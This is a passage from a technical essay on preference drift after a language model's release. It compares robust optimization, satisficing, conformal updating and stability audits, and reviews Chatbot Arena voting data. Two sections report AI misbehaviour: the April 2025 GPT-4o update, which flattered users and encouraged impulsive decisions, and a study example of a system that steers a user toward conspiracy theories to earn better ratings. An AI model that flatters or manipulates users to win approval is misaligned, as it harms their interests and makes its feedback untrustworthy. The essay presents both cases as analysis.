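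Guo then trains the whole system further on the quality of the decisions it produces, with a small penalty on the size of the radius. The test was a daily choice of portfolio from 20 large American companies, with 515 trading days held out at the end:

| Method | Annual return | Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts in every stock | 6.9% | 0.49 |
| Forecast, no guarding | −25.2% | −0.74 |
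| Guarding around past returns | 4.6% | 0.37 |
| Guarding around the forecast, fixed radius | 27.5% | 1.34 |
| Guarding around the forecast, learned radius | 26.3% | 1.30 |

Guarding against shifts within a radius of the forecast worked very well, whereas acting on the forecast alone was disastrous. Letting the radius vary added little. The learned radius was about a third smaller on average than the fixed one, and it gave slightly lower returns and slightly smaller losses on the worst days. When Guo removed the pinball loss, the radius collapsed and the portfolio lost money. Removing the extra training on decisions made almost no difference. These results come from one set of stocks over one test period.

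The learned radius covered only 76% of the errors, not 90%. Guo attributes this to choosing settings for performance and penalizing large radii. But coverage stayed at about 75% without the penalty and without the extra training on decisions, so the cause may instead be that errors were larger in the test period than in the earlier data. A developer who forecasts preferences faces the same risk and has far fewer past errors to learn from.

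### Betting on the forecast

A forecast can do more than set a radius, because it can also give the probability of a shift. Suppose group B is at 20% today and might jump to 60% just after release. If it does, short answers will score 0.52 and medium answers 0.70, so guarding gains 0.18. If it doesn't, guarding loses 0.14. With a probability p of the jump, guarding pays when

0.18p > 0.14(1 − p)

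which means p above 0.4375, or about 44%.

| Probability of the jump | Short answers | Medium answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 25% | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 44% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

A developer using DRO with a radius of 0.4 would choose medium answers in every row, even if the jump were almost impossible. A developer who trusts the probability of the jump would choose short answers when it is below 44%, medium answers when it is between 44% and about 93%, and long answers above that.

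The timing of the jump matters too. If it comes halfway through the model's life, guarding loses 0.14 for the first half and gains 0.18 for the second, so even if the jump is certain, guarding gains only 0.02 on average. Guarding is then worthwhile only if the jump is at least 87.5% likely.

Supporters of DRO can object that nobody knows the probability. Two forecasters who put it at 30% and 60% would ship different models, even though they face the same worst case. The calculation also gives a point of satisfaction lost the same weight as a point gained. A developer who considers a drop in satisfaction after the jump twice as bad as the same drop in normal times should guard once the probability passes 28%. Still, guarding against the jump lowers satisfaction by 0.14 whenever the jump doesn't happen, and a developer who refuses to estimate the probability can't tell whether the protection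 is worth that loss.

### Guarding lightly and correcting often

Because waiting has an advantage, the developer could go further and hardly guard at all, then fix the model soon after users change. Suppose the jump comes six months into the year, and the developer needs one month to notice it and switch to medium answers. The loss in that month is 0.18. Guarding from the start would have lost 0.14 a month for six months, or 0.84. Waiting loses less unless the correction takes longer than about 4.7 months, and it loses nothing if the jump never comes.

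Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, provide a setting that corrects itself in this way. Their method adjusts the width of prediction sets to reach a target coverage, such as 90%. After each outcome, it updates

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where α is the target error rate (here 0.1), errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the outcome and 0 if it didn't, and αₜ is the error rate used to build the current set. A lower αₜ gives a wider set. With γ = 0.005, the step size they used, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the width settles only when about one outcome in ten is a miss. Nobody has to forecast the shift.

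The tests used the volatility of share prices and county vote totals from the 2020 American presidential election, with the counties ordered by time zone to imitate election-night reporting. In both tests, prediction sets with a fixed setting fell well below 90% coverage at times, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The self-adjusting sets stayed close to 90%.

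The method's guarantee needs no assumption about how the data change, but it covers only the average over time. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as a weaker guarantee than ordinary conformal methods give when the data don't drift. The sets could miss often during a crisis and make up for it in calm periods. The guarantee also takes many outcomes to become useful. After T outcomes, the average error rate is within

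(0.9 + γ) / (γT)

of the 10% target, which at γ = 0.005 is 181/T. Getting within 5 percentage points takes about 3,600 outcomes. A popular chatbot could collect that many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a day, but with one survey a month it would take 300 years. A larger γ speeds this up but makes the width less stable. Gibbs and Candès list delayed outcomes and outcomes that arrive in batches as open problems.

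A developer can widen a prediction set instantly, but changing what a language model has learned usually means retraining it. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) adapt DPO to changing preferences by multiplying each comparison's loss by a weight that shrinks exponentially with its age. With a factor of 0.9 per month, a comparison that is a year older than the newest one counts for 28% as much. Their method clearly beat ordinary DPO when preferences changed, gradually or suddenly, and did as well when preferences stayed the same. But they simulated the changes, for example by switching from one reward model to another partway through the data. The method also fits the model to current preferences, so it doesn't anticipate later changes.

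### Can models keep up without retraining?

Correction would be faster still if a model could work out from its conversations with a user that the user's preferences had changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation. In one example, a restaurant owner at first wants emotional support in the form of stories, but after several events in her life she prefers step-by-step plans. The conversations mention these events but not always the new preference. The model must choose the reply she would want now from five options, one of which fits her old preference.

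The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores can fall below chance because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models got wrong without the conversation history. When the models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply 29% of the time, against 25% if their errors were spread evenly. Their accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty was in using a long history at all.

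A follow-up with 200 questions and two newer models isolates the problem of change better:

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help the models, but telling them about the change did. Searching the history for relevant passages made them less accurate, because a conversation about a new job or an illness rarely uses the same words as a later question about style. Given the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority of three human annotators identified the new preference in 87% of the 60 cases they checked.

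A developer who hopes to correct a model often should ask users whether they still want the same kind of answer. In a 13-week study of 160 people by Li and colleagues, large changes in several related preferences followed only 17.5% of planned life events, so an assistant that asked after every such event would often ask unnecessarily.

### When fast feedback misleads

Frequent correction also depends on feedback that reflects what users want. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that such ratings can favor agreeable answers and that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behavior.

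The usual checks didn't stop OpenAI from releasing the update to ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive results from users. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

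It isn't obvious that any radius around the earlier comparisons would have prevented this, because the reward signal measured the wrong thing. A developer who corrects the model often risks being tempted to use the fastest feedback. A user can give a rating in a second, while finding out whether advice helped someone may take months.

The episode also shows the benefit of being able to correct a model quickly. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours, so the flattering model was in wide use for only a few days.

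### Sudden breaks, short records and released weights

A sudden break can't be predicted from a steady trend, and a record without breaks is weaker evidence of future stability than it seems. If breaks are equally likely in any month, two years without one are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a 78% chance of a break in the coming year. The break-even probability for guarding against a jump just after release is 44%, and the developer would need more than five years without a break to rule out a higher chance. Few chatbots have a record that long, and their early users may have little in common with their current ones.

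Breaks can also happen in something nobody was measuring. After the rollback, OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. A developer who tracked only whether users preferred short or long answers would have missed this change.

Short records make gradual drift hard to forecast as well. With two years of data, the developer can test a twelve-month forecast only once without reusing data, and one error is almost no help in estimating the 90th percentile. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) notes that many earlier methods need either advance knowledge of the drift or several samples from each period. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) needs neither. It uses the data to choose how far back to look, and does nearly as well as if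 the best cutoff were known in advance. But it estimates only the current distribution, so the developer still has to forecast how that distribution will change.

Forecasting only up to the next update works least well for models whose weights anyone can download. The developer can publish a better version but can't recall the old one, so the forecast has to cover however long people keep using it. If group B keeps growing by a point a month from 32%, its average share is 35% over six months but 50% over three years. Short answers are the best choice over six months, but over three years they score 0.60, below long answers at 0.65 and medium ones at 0.70. The developer of a downloadable model therefore has more reason to guard against shift than a company that runs its own model, even if both have the same users and the same forecast.

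### When the model causes the shift

A model can also cause drift by changing the people who use it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study models that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Such effects are common whenever predictions concern people, according to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026).

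Retraining on the latest data can then keep switching the model between short and long answers. Suppose that short answers leave users wanting more detail, so group B's share rises to 60% whenever the developer uses them, and that long answers tire users, so the share falls back to 20%. After a period of short answers, long answers score best on the latest data, with 0.72 against 0.70 for medium ones. The developer switches to long answers, the share falls to 20%, and short answers score best again. Each forecast fits the last period but is wrong about the next, because the switch changes group B's share. Users get 0.52 from short answers and 0.44 from long ones, while medium answers would have given them 0.70 the whole time.

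Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles down if the model's influence is weak enough. Let ε be the most the data distribution can move, in Wasserstein distance, for each unit of change in the model's parameters. Retraining converges when

ε < γ/β

where γ is now the minimum curvature of the loss and β limits how quickly its slope can change. Above that limit, retraining may never converge. Even when it does, the model it settles on may not be the best one, because each round of retraining takes the users' reaction to the last model as given. The theorem requires a convex loss, so it doesn't cover language models directly. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that retraining can settle even under strong influence if part of what the model predicts stays stable and the training is suitably regularized. It also finds limits on what a developer can learn about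 these effects from the record of past retraining.

A model that settles may have done so by changing its users. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to love them if he did. A system trained to maximize his ratings over time will show them to him anyway, because his later good ratings outweigh a few bad ones at first. Retraining the reward model on Bob's latest preferences doesn't necessarily help, because by then he wants conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an AI system should aim for when preferences can change. All eight are flawed, either because they allow undesirable influence or because they are so cautious that the system may do nothing useful.

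Low drift in the past therefore may not mean low drift after an update. If the algebra assistant gives full solutions all year, the pupils may come to depend on them, and surveys will show stable preferences, as forecast. The developer would conclude that little guarding is necessary, although the assistant partly caused the stability. A new version that gave hints might start a shift that the developer could not have predicted from the record.

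Carroll and colleagues measure a system's influence against how preferences would have changed if the system had done nothing. The developer could approximate this baseline by withholding the assistant from a random group of pupils for a term and surveying everyone before and after. The difference between the groups would show how much of the change the assistant caused. If the pupils with the assistant had lost interest in hints and the others hadn't, the developer would still have to decide which group's preferences to train on.

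## Choosing a tolerable loss instead of a shift size

A developer with no forecast they trust can instead decide how large a drop in satisfaction they could tolerate. A product team that has watched complaints and cancellations for a few years can often say that an average satisfaction of 0.75 would be disappointing but bearable, and that at 0.60 users would leave. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) argue for this approach in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*. They think people are typically unable to reason about the size of distribution shifts, whereas analysts can use past data to settle on a tolerable error or cost.

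A radius also gives the developer no guarantee against shifts just beyond it. At a radius of 0.17, DRO picks short answers in the two-group example without accounting for how badly they would do after a larger shift. A developer who starts from a tolerable loss can instead look for a model whose performance falls slowly, however far the users shift.

### Robust satisficing

Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, turned this idea into an optimization problem. The developer fixes τ, now the highest average loss they would accept, and looks for the model with the smallest k ≥ 0 that satisfies

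E_{z∼P}[ℓ(z; θ)] − τ ≤ k · D(P, P₀) for every distribution P

The number k, called the model's fragility, limits how far the loss can rise above τ per unit of shift. The condition covers every distribution, so it has no radius, but it allows the loss to exceed τ by more after a larger shift.

The distance is zero when P is the training distribution, so the model has to meet the target on that distribution. If it doesn't, no value of k is large enough, and *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023) treats its fragility as infinite. A model that meets the target under any shift has a fragility of zero.

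In the two-group example, a satisfaction target of 0.75 means τ = 0.25. Short answers score 0.84 today and lose 0.008 for each percentage point that group B gains, so they meet the target up to a shift of 0.1125. The ratio of their shortfall to the size of the shift is largest when everyone belongs to group B. The shift is then 0.8 and satisfaction is 0.2, which is 0.55 below the target, so k is 0.55 / 0.8, or about 0.69.

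| Satisfaction target | Shift that short answers survive | Fragility of short answers | Fragility of medium answers | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 | Infinite | Short |
| 0.75 | 0.1125 | 0.69 | Infinite | Short |
| 0.71 | 0.1625 | 0.64 | Infinite | Short |
| 0.70 | 0.175 | 0.63 | 0 | Medium |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | Medium |

Long answers miss all these targets today. A target above 0.84 would rule out every style. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) applies the method to pricing, where the seller likewise can't set a revenue target above the most they could earn on the reference distribution.

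The jump between 0.71 and 0.70 disappears if the developer can mix styles, for example by giving medium answers to a random share of requests:

| Satisfaction target | Share of medium answers | Satisfaction today | Loss per 10-point shift toward group B | Satisfaction at 50% group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0% | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| 0.77 | 50% | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 64% | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
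| 0.70 | 100% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

The developer accepts the whole tolerable loss at deployment so that satisfaction declines more slowly later. With a target of 0.77, satisfaction drops below the target as soon as group B grows at all. Giving only short answers would have kept satisfaction above 0.77 until group B had gained 8.75 points, though satisfaction would have fallen twice as fast.

So a developer who wants to stay above the target for as long as possible needs instead to find the largest shift under which the model still meets it. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) notes that classical robust problems can be rewritten as a search for the largest uncertainty set over which a solution still meets a target. At a target of 0.77, that search leads to short answers, while robust satisficing leads to the half-and-half mix. Which is better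 depends on how much harm a small miss would do.

### The smallest shift that breaks a finished model

The same question can serve as an audit of a model that already exists. Namkoong and colleagues define a model's stability as the smallest shift that pushes its average loss up to a threshold y:

min over P of KL(P ‖ P₀), subject to E_{z∼P}[ℓ(z; θ)] ≥ y

The worst distribution weights each example in proportion to exp(λℓ), so the auditor can raise λ until the weighted average loss reaches y. For short answers and a satisfaction threshold of 0.75, this happens at λ = 0.75. Group B then makes up 31.25% of users, and the KL divergence is 0.035. The audit uses the model's losses on existing data and requires no retraining.

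Namkoong and colleagues compare this approach to an argument about smoking and lung cancer. An unrecorded factor, such as a hormone, might have explained the link, but researchers worked out how strong that factor would have to be and found it implausible. A developer can likewise ask a sales team whether group B could plausibly reach 31.25%.

They tested the audit on American survey data from 2015, with models that predict whether a low-income person has visited a doctor in the past two weeks. They allowed shifts only in a few core variables, such as education and working hours, and set the threshold at an error rate of 44%.

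| Model | Error rate on 2015 test data | Smallest breaking shift (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.9% | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 |

An analyst looking only at the error rate would have picked LightGBM. Its accuracy fell substantially on data from later years, up to 2018, while logistic regression and the random forest held steady. LightGBM had relied too heavily on the number of home visits by health workers, which changed a lot over that period. The audit was less good at ranking the other two models, which did about equally well in later years despite their different scores.

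A second test compared ways of scheduling jobs in a queue. A neural network had the lowest average cost under the conditions it was trained on, at 1,869 compared with 1,904 for a simple rule. But the simple rule had a slightly larger breaking shift, 0.236 compared with 0.225, and it performed better when Namkoong and colleagues simulated five changes in how fast jobs arrived or were completed.

Because the audit uses KL divergence, it would never flag a group missing from the data, such as group C in the earlier example. The result is also harder to estimate at large thresholds, because it then depends on a few rare examples with high loss. Namkoong and colleagues prove that no estimator can avoid this problem for a certain kind of loss.

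In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) extend the audit to let the examples change as well as their weights. The auditor then has to set the relative penalties for the two kinds of change. They suggest an infinite penalty for changing a label, which would rule out changed verdicts. A developer worried about preference shift would need a finite one.

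A breaking shift can also be defined by a change in a decision instead of a loss. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes a measure by Gupta and Rothenhäusler, the smallest shift that changes the sign of an estimate. In the two-group example, the corresponding shift is 0.175, where medium answers overtake short ones. For preference data, the shift can be tiny. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) looks for small sets of comparisons whose removal reorders the leading models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers.

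### What each method reduces, and at what cost

Robust satisficing and DRO protect against shift in different ways. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, prove a bound for each on the extra loss in use, meaning the loss above that of the best possible model for the new users. Write P₁ for the distribution in use and D for Wasserstein distance. With high probability, the extra loss is at most:

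- Ordinary training: L · D(P₀, P₁) + gap + sampling error
- DRO: L · (distance from P₁ to the uncertainty set) + Λ(ρ) + gap + sampling error
- Satisficing: k · D(P₀, P₁) + ε + gap + sampling error

L is the most that any model's loss can change per unit of distance. Under ordinary training, the whole shift is multiplied by L. With DRO, only the part of the shift outside the uncertainty set is multiplied by L, and that part is zero once the radius ρ is large enough to cover P₁. In exchange, the developer accepts the penalty Λ(ρ), which grows with ρ and measures how much the loss of the best model for the training distribution could rise within the radius.

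Satisficing replaces the rate L with the fragility k, which is never larger than L, and leaves the distance unchanged. Its penalty is the tolerance ε, the amount by which τ exceeds the lowest achievable loss on the training data. A larger ε usually means a smaller k.

The gap is the lowest achievable loss on the training distribution minus the lowest on P₁. It is the same for all three methods, and it can be negative if the new users are harder to please. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, rather than at the very slow n^(−1/d) rate that made the Wasserstein radius so large in high dimensions.

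This table lists the terms, excluding sampling error, when group B grows from 20% to 50% (a shift of 0.3) and the developer can mix styles. L is 0.8 and the gap is −0.14.

| Method | Shift term | Penalty | Bound on extra loss | Actual extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.24 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| DRO, radius 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Satisficing, target 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
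| Satisficing, target 0.70 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |

The DRO bound is no better than the one for ordinary training, even though DRO chooses medium answers, the best style for the new mix. This is because Λ(ρ) measures the sensitivity of short answers, which ordinary training chooses, rather than the sensitivity of the model DRO picks. Comparing the bounds can therefore make DRO look worse than it is.

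Sometimes DRO gives the same result as ordinary training. Li and colleagues give an example in which the developer picks x between 0 and 1 and has a loss of |1 − xz|, where z is always 1 in training. Ordinary training and DRO with any radius below 1 both give x = 1, while satisficing with ε = 0.6 gives x = 0.4. If z moves to 3, the loss is 2 for the first two methods and 0.2 for satisficing. If z stays at 1, the loss is 0 for the first two and 0.6 for satisficing.

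### Knowing how far, or knowing which way

Reliable learning under arbitrary shift is generally impossible without outside information, so Li and colleagues give both methods the same partial information and compare the results.

Suppose the developer knows how far users will move but not in which direction. They set DRO's radius to that distance and satisficing's τ to the ordinary model's worst possible loss at that distance. The two penalties are then equal apart from sampling error. Satisficing still adds k times the whole shift, while DRO adds nothing further because its radius covers the shift, so the comparison favors DRO.

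Now suppose the developer knows the direction but has to guess the distance. The DRO radius is the guess, and τ is the ordinary model's loss after a shift of that size in that direction. Satisficing now has the smaller penalty, because it prepares for one particular future instead of the worst one within the radius. It also has the smaller shift term if

guessed distance / true distance ≤ 1 − k/L

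If k is half of L, for example, the guess has to be at most half the true distance. When the guess is too high, DRO has the smaller shift term and satisficing has the smaller penalty, so the bounds don't show which method is better. If the known direction is the worst one, satisficing no longer has the smaller penalty, and the comparison favors DRO unless the guess is far too low.

The two-group developer might expect group B to grow by 5 percentage points but see it grow by 30. With a radius of 0.05, DRO selects short answers, which score 0.60 after the actual shift. Satisficing with the matching target of 0.80 selects 29% medium answers and scores 0.63. If the 5-point forecast had been right, satisficing would have scored 0.77 and DRO 0.80.

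Li and colleagues simulated a shop that orders two products before it knows the demand. Average demand is 50 units each, with a standard deviation of 2. A leftover unit costs 1, a missing unit costs 3 for product 1 and 5 for product 2, and the shop has room for 105 units. If demand follows this distribution, the best order is about 51 units of product 1 and 52 of product 2. If demand for product 2 then rose by 16, the shop would be about 14 units short, which would cost 70. The same rise for product 1 would cost about 44. Both robust methods therefore tend to stock more of product 2.

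When the distance was known and 500 directions were drawn at random, DRO generally had lower losses than satisficing at every distance tried. Satisficing did worse overall than ordinary ordering, and its results got worse as the distance grew.

In the known-direction test, the true shift was 16 and the guesses ranged from a third of that to four times as much. When demand rose mainly for product 2, satisficing and DRO both beat ordinary ordering if the guess was far too low, and satisficing could beat DRO. When the guess was too high, DRO did better. When demand rose mainly for product 1, both methods protected the wrong product, and as the guess increased, satisficing got worse quickly and DRO more slowly.

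A larger test involved ten stores with an average demand of 20 units each. Managers stock the stores in advance at 5, 10 or 20 per unit, then move stock between stores or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Demand rises in a known direction by a distance of 4, which would be about 1.3 extra units per store if spread evenly. The relative performance depended on the guess and on the price of stock:

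| | Guess far too low | Guess too high |
|---|---|---|
| Stock costs 5 | Satisficing cheaper than DRO | DRO overstocks and costs much more than either alternative |
| Stock costs 20 | Smaller advantage for satisficing | DRO can be cheaper, and satisficing can cost more than ordinary ordering |

These are average costs. At the 95th percentile of cost, satisficing was generally cheaper than DRO at all three prices and for most guesses. A repeat with a true shift of 3 gave broadly similar results.

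Satisficing has its clearest advantage when the guess at the size of the shift is much too low. A developer who relies on a market plan knows the direction of the coming shift better than its size, which seems to favor satisficing, but market plans tend to overestimate the size. A trend that speeds up after the last survey would be a better example of when to use satisficing.

### The target is a judgment too

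People can't always name an acceptable loss. A DPO loss of 0.60 is as hard for a product team to interpret as a KL radius of 0.08. (If every comparison had the same score gap, that loss would mean the model gives the chosen answer a 55% chance of winning.) Supporters of targeting a tolerable loss can reply that the developer doesn't need an absolute figure. Long and colleagues let the decision maker state the target as a loss relative to the ordinary model, so a developer could accept, say, a 2% drop in today's satisfaction and get as much protection as that allows.

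This reply changes the question, though, because a score of 0.70 might be acceptable for a few months after an unexpected change in users but not as the everyday standard. In the two-group example, a developer who sets 0.70 as the target gets medium answers and gives up 0.14 from the first day, even if group B has no prospect of growing. One remedy is to set two limits, as *Strengthened and Faster Linear Approximation to Joint Chance Constraints with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2024) does for a related class of problems. Its method searches for the largest radius at which the worst-case chance of failure stays below one limit and today's cost stays below the other.

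Whether 0.14 is worth giving up still depends on how likely the shift is. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) discuss this challenge to robust satisficing as a norm for long-term policy, where supporters recommend it because nobody can supply probabilities. The norm may seem sensible only because people assume that small departures from expectation are more likely than large ones. Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should settle for an acceptable result when they could optimize and include robustness in what they optimize for. A defender can answer that developers who have a probability for the shift should use it, as in the bet on group B's jump, and that a target is for developers who don't have one.

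There is an older dispute about info-gap theory, the version that maximizes the shift a decision can survive. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) objects that the theory only finds decisions that are robust near a possibly poor estimate, and that the idea goes back to the "radius of stability" of the 1960s. Long and colleagues' version partly avoids the first objection because it covers every distribution. But it still measures distance from the training data, so if those data describe the users badly, the model is allowed to do badly for them.

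### The distance is still the developer's choice

Fragility is loss per unit of distance, so it depends on how the developer measures distance. Suppose 40% of users leave and newcomers from another country with the same mix of tastes replace them. The shift is 0.4 if the developer measures it by country, but satisfaction doesn't change. A shift of only 0.175 in the mix of tastes lowers satisfaction with short answers by 0.14.

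Other fields have the same problem. *Severe but Harmless* (2026), on time-series forecasting, cites one study that found a correlation above 0.60 between Wasserstein distance and loss across data sets, but also several in which the size of a shift was a poor guide to its effect. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which losing a whole group of data columns to a fault does little harm, while a short delay in updating another column does a lot. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) keeps the target but replaces the distance between distributions with the gap between the forecast and the actual outcome, which can lead to a different decision.

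The best reply is to learn the distance from data. Naumann, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport*, adjust the distance between points so that movements like those already observed count as short. They report that their method models shifts substantially more reliably in synthetic and real data. For a chatbot, this would mean following the same users over time and recording how their verdicts change. An unfamiliar kind of change would then look more distant than it may be.

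### The same models by another route

*On the Equivalence and Performance of Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Satisficing*, by Wang, Ran and colleagues, proves that the two methods share one family of solutions if the loss is convex and both use Wasserstein distance, so choosing a target instead of a radius doesn't lead to any new models. To convert a target τ into a radius, the developer divides 1 by the rate at which fragility falls as τ rises.

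In the two-group example with mixing, fragility falls from 0.8 to 0 as τ rises by 0.14. The rate is about 5.7, so the radius is 0.175 for every target between 0.70 and 0.84. At that radius, all the mixes have the same worst case, so DRO does not favor any of them. DRO gives only short answers at smaller radii and only medium answers at larger ones. A developer who tries ten radii will almost certainly get only two different models, whereas trying ten different targets in that range gives ten.

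This may partly explain why *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) found that satisficing generally did better than robust optimization in supervised learning tests where cross-validation set both the target and the radius. Wang and colleagues also find that performance in practice can depend on how the developer selects the setting.

The equivalence can fail when the problem isn't convex. Wang and colleagues give a small example with three yes-or-no choices in which satisficing finds a solution that DRO doesn't reach at any radius. The loss for fine-tuning a language model isn't convex either, so a developer can't assume that a target and a radius will lead to the same model, or convert one into the other without training both.

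## How far preferences have moved after release

A radius, a forecast and a tolerable loss all work best when the developer has some idea of how much users change after release. Estimates of this change depend heavily on what researchers measured. People's standards for an acceptable answer rose quickly in 2023 and 2024. Their choices between two answers changed much less, at least over the period with the best data. The mix of requests changed the most.

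### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write a request and see answers from two anonymous models. They can vote for either answer, call it a tie or choose "both are bad". Some of these models stayed fixed for months, either because the vendor offered a dated version that it promised not to change or because the weights were public. Chen and colleagues analyzed the 1,260,967 votes on pairs of fixed models from May 2023 to August 2024. Because the models were fixed, any change in the verdicts must come from the voters, their requests, the website or the way companies ran the models.

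For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. This trend is pieced together from many short records, since half the votes are on pairs that were on the site together for about two months or less. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall, and votes in the second period came on average 5.3 months after those in the first.

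The models on the site improved enough that a typical one from August 2024 should score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last. By this measure, rising standards offset the whole improvement.

Chen and colleagues tested several other explanations:

| Possible cause | How they checked | Rise per month (points) |
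|---|---|---|
| Harder requests | Adjusted for language, difficulty, length and number of messages | 1.57 |
| Harder requests | Kept only easy, single-message requests in English | 1.30 |
| Changes in how companies ran the models | Kept only models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Changes to the website | Compared votes only between one page change and the next | 1.03 to 2.61 |
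| Different voters | Followed the same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Different voters | Followed the same voter on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 |

The last two rows are the most informative. Returning voters became harsher, so the shift didn't come only from strict newcomers replacing easygoing early enthusiasts. Newcomers were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. Meeting a strong model in one round didn't make a voter harsher in the next, so voters' standards seem to build up slowly from all the AI they have used.

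The direction of the trend is hard to doubt, but its size is less certain. Of the 40 models with a long enough record to check, only eight kept a stable answer length, so many of the "fixed" models may have changed slightly in use. The data count each network address as one voter, but a household or an office can share an address. They also contain no text, so Chen and colleagues couldn't compare verdicts on identical requests. By one standard calculation, unrecorded features of the requests would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain the trend away. But that calculation assumes a limit on how predictable a single vote can be, and a looser limit lowers the figure to 2.7.

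The 7.8-point rise in one verdict's share gives a radius of at least 0.078 in total variation distance, because that distance is never smaller than the change in any single share. The distance would be larger only if another verdict had also gained share. The same change is a KL divergence of 0.021 or a chi-square divergence of 0.046.

### Why the ranking held while the standard rose

The extra "both are bad" votes came from people who would earlier have picked a winner, and the share of ties didn't change. Among the 2024 votes that still picked a winner, the stronger model won 66.5%, with no trend. The 95% interval for the total change in that share over those seven months is -1.9 to +1.9 points, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points.

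Psychologists have long found that people's comparisons are more stable than their ratings. People judge whether an answer is acceptable against a remembered standard, which changes with experience. They don't need that standard to choose between two answers on the same screen.

Voters' rising standards matter little for DPO and for reward models trained on comparisons, because both learn from votes that pick a winner, and higher standards mostly lead voters to reject both answers rather than switch their pick. But voters are most likely to reject both when a request is too hard for either model, so the remaining comparisons will tend to cover easier requests. A developer who discards the "both are bad" votes would then have less and less data on the requests where the models most need to improve.

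Absolute labels, however, can bias a reward model when raters become stricter over time. Suppose raters accept or reject one answer at a time, and their acceptance rate for answers of a given quality falls from 84.5% one year to 76.7% the next. If they saw mostly concise answers in the first year and mostly detailed ones of equal quality in the second, a reward model trained on the pooled labels would score concise answers about 0.5 higher in log-odds. It would then give a concise answer a 62% chance of beating an equally good detailed one, instead of 50%.

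A tolerable loss stated as an average rating has the same weakness. If a team decided in 2023 that satisfaction must stay above 0.75, an unchanged model could later fall below that line even if nobody's choice between any two answers had changed. More robust training wouldn't restore the rating. Settings adjusted automatically from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also have this problem, since a method that guards against a larger shift after every bad rating will respond to stricter ratings as if the population had shifted.

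Chen and colleagues tried a practical remedy on 18 models with many votes. "Both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of them, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. For each model, they estimated the monthly rise from pairs that didn't include it and subtracted that from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month. A developer can make a similar correction by keeping an old version of the model in the pool that raters judge. If rejections of the old and new versions both rise by five points, the new one has probably not got worse.

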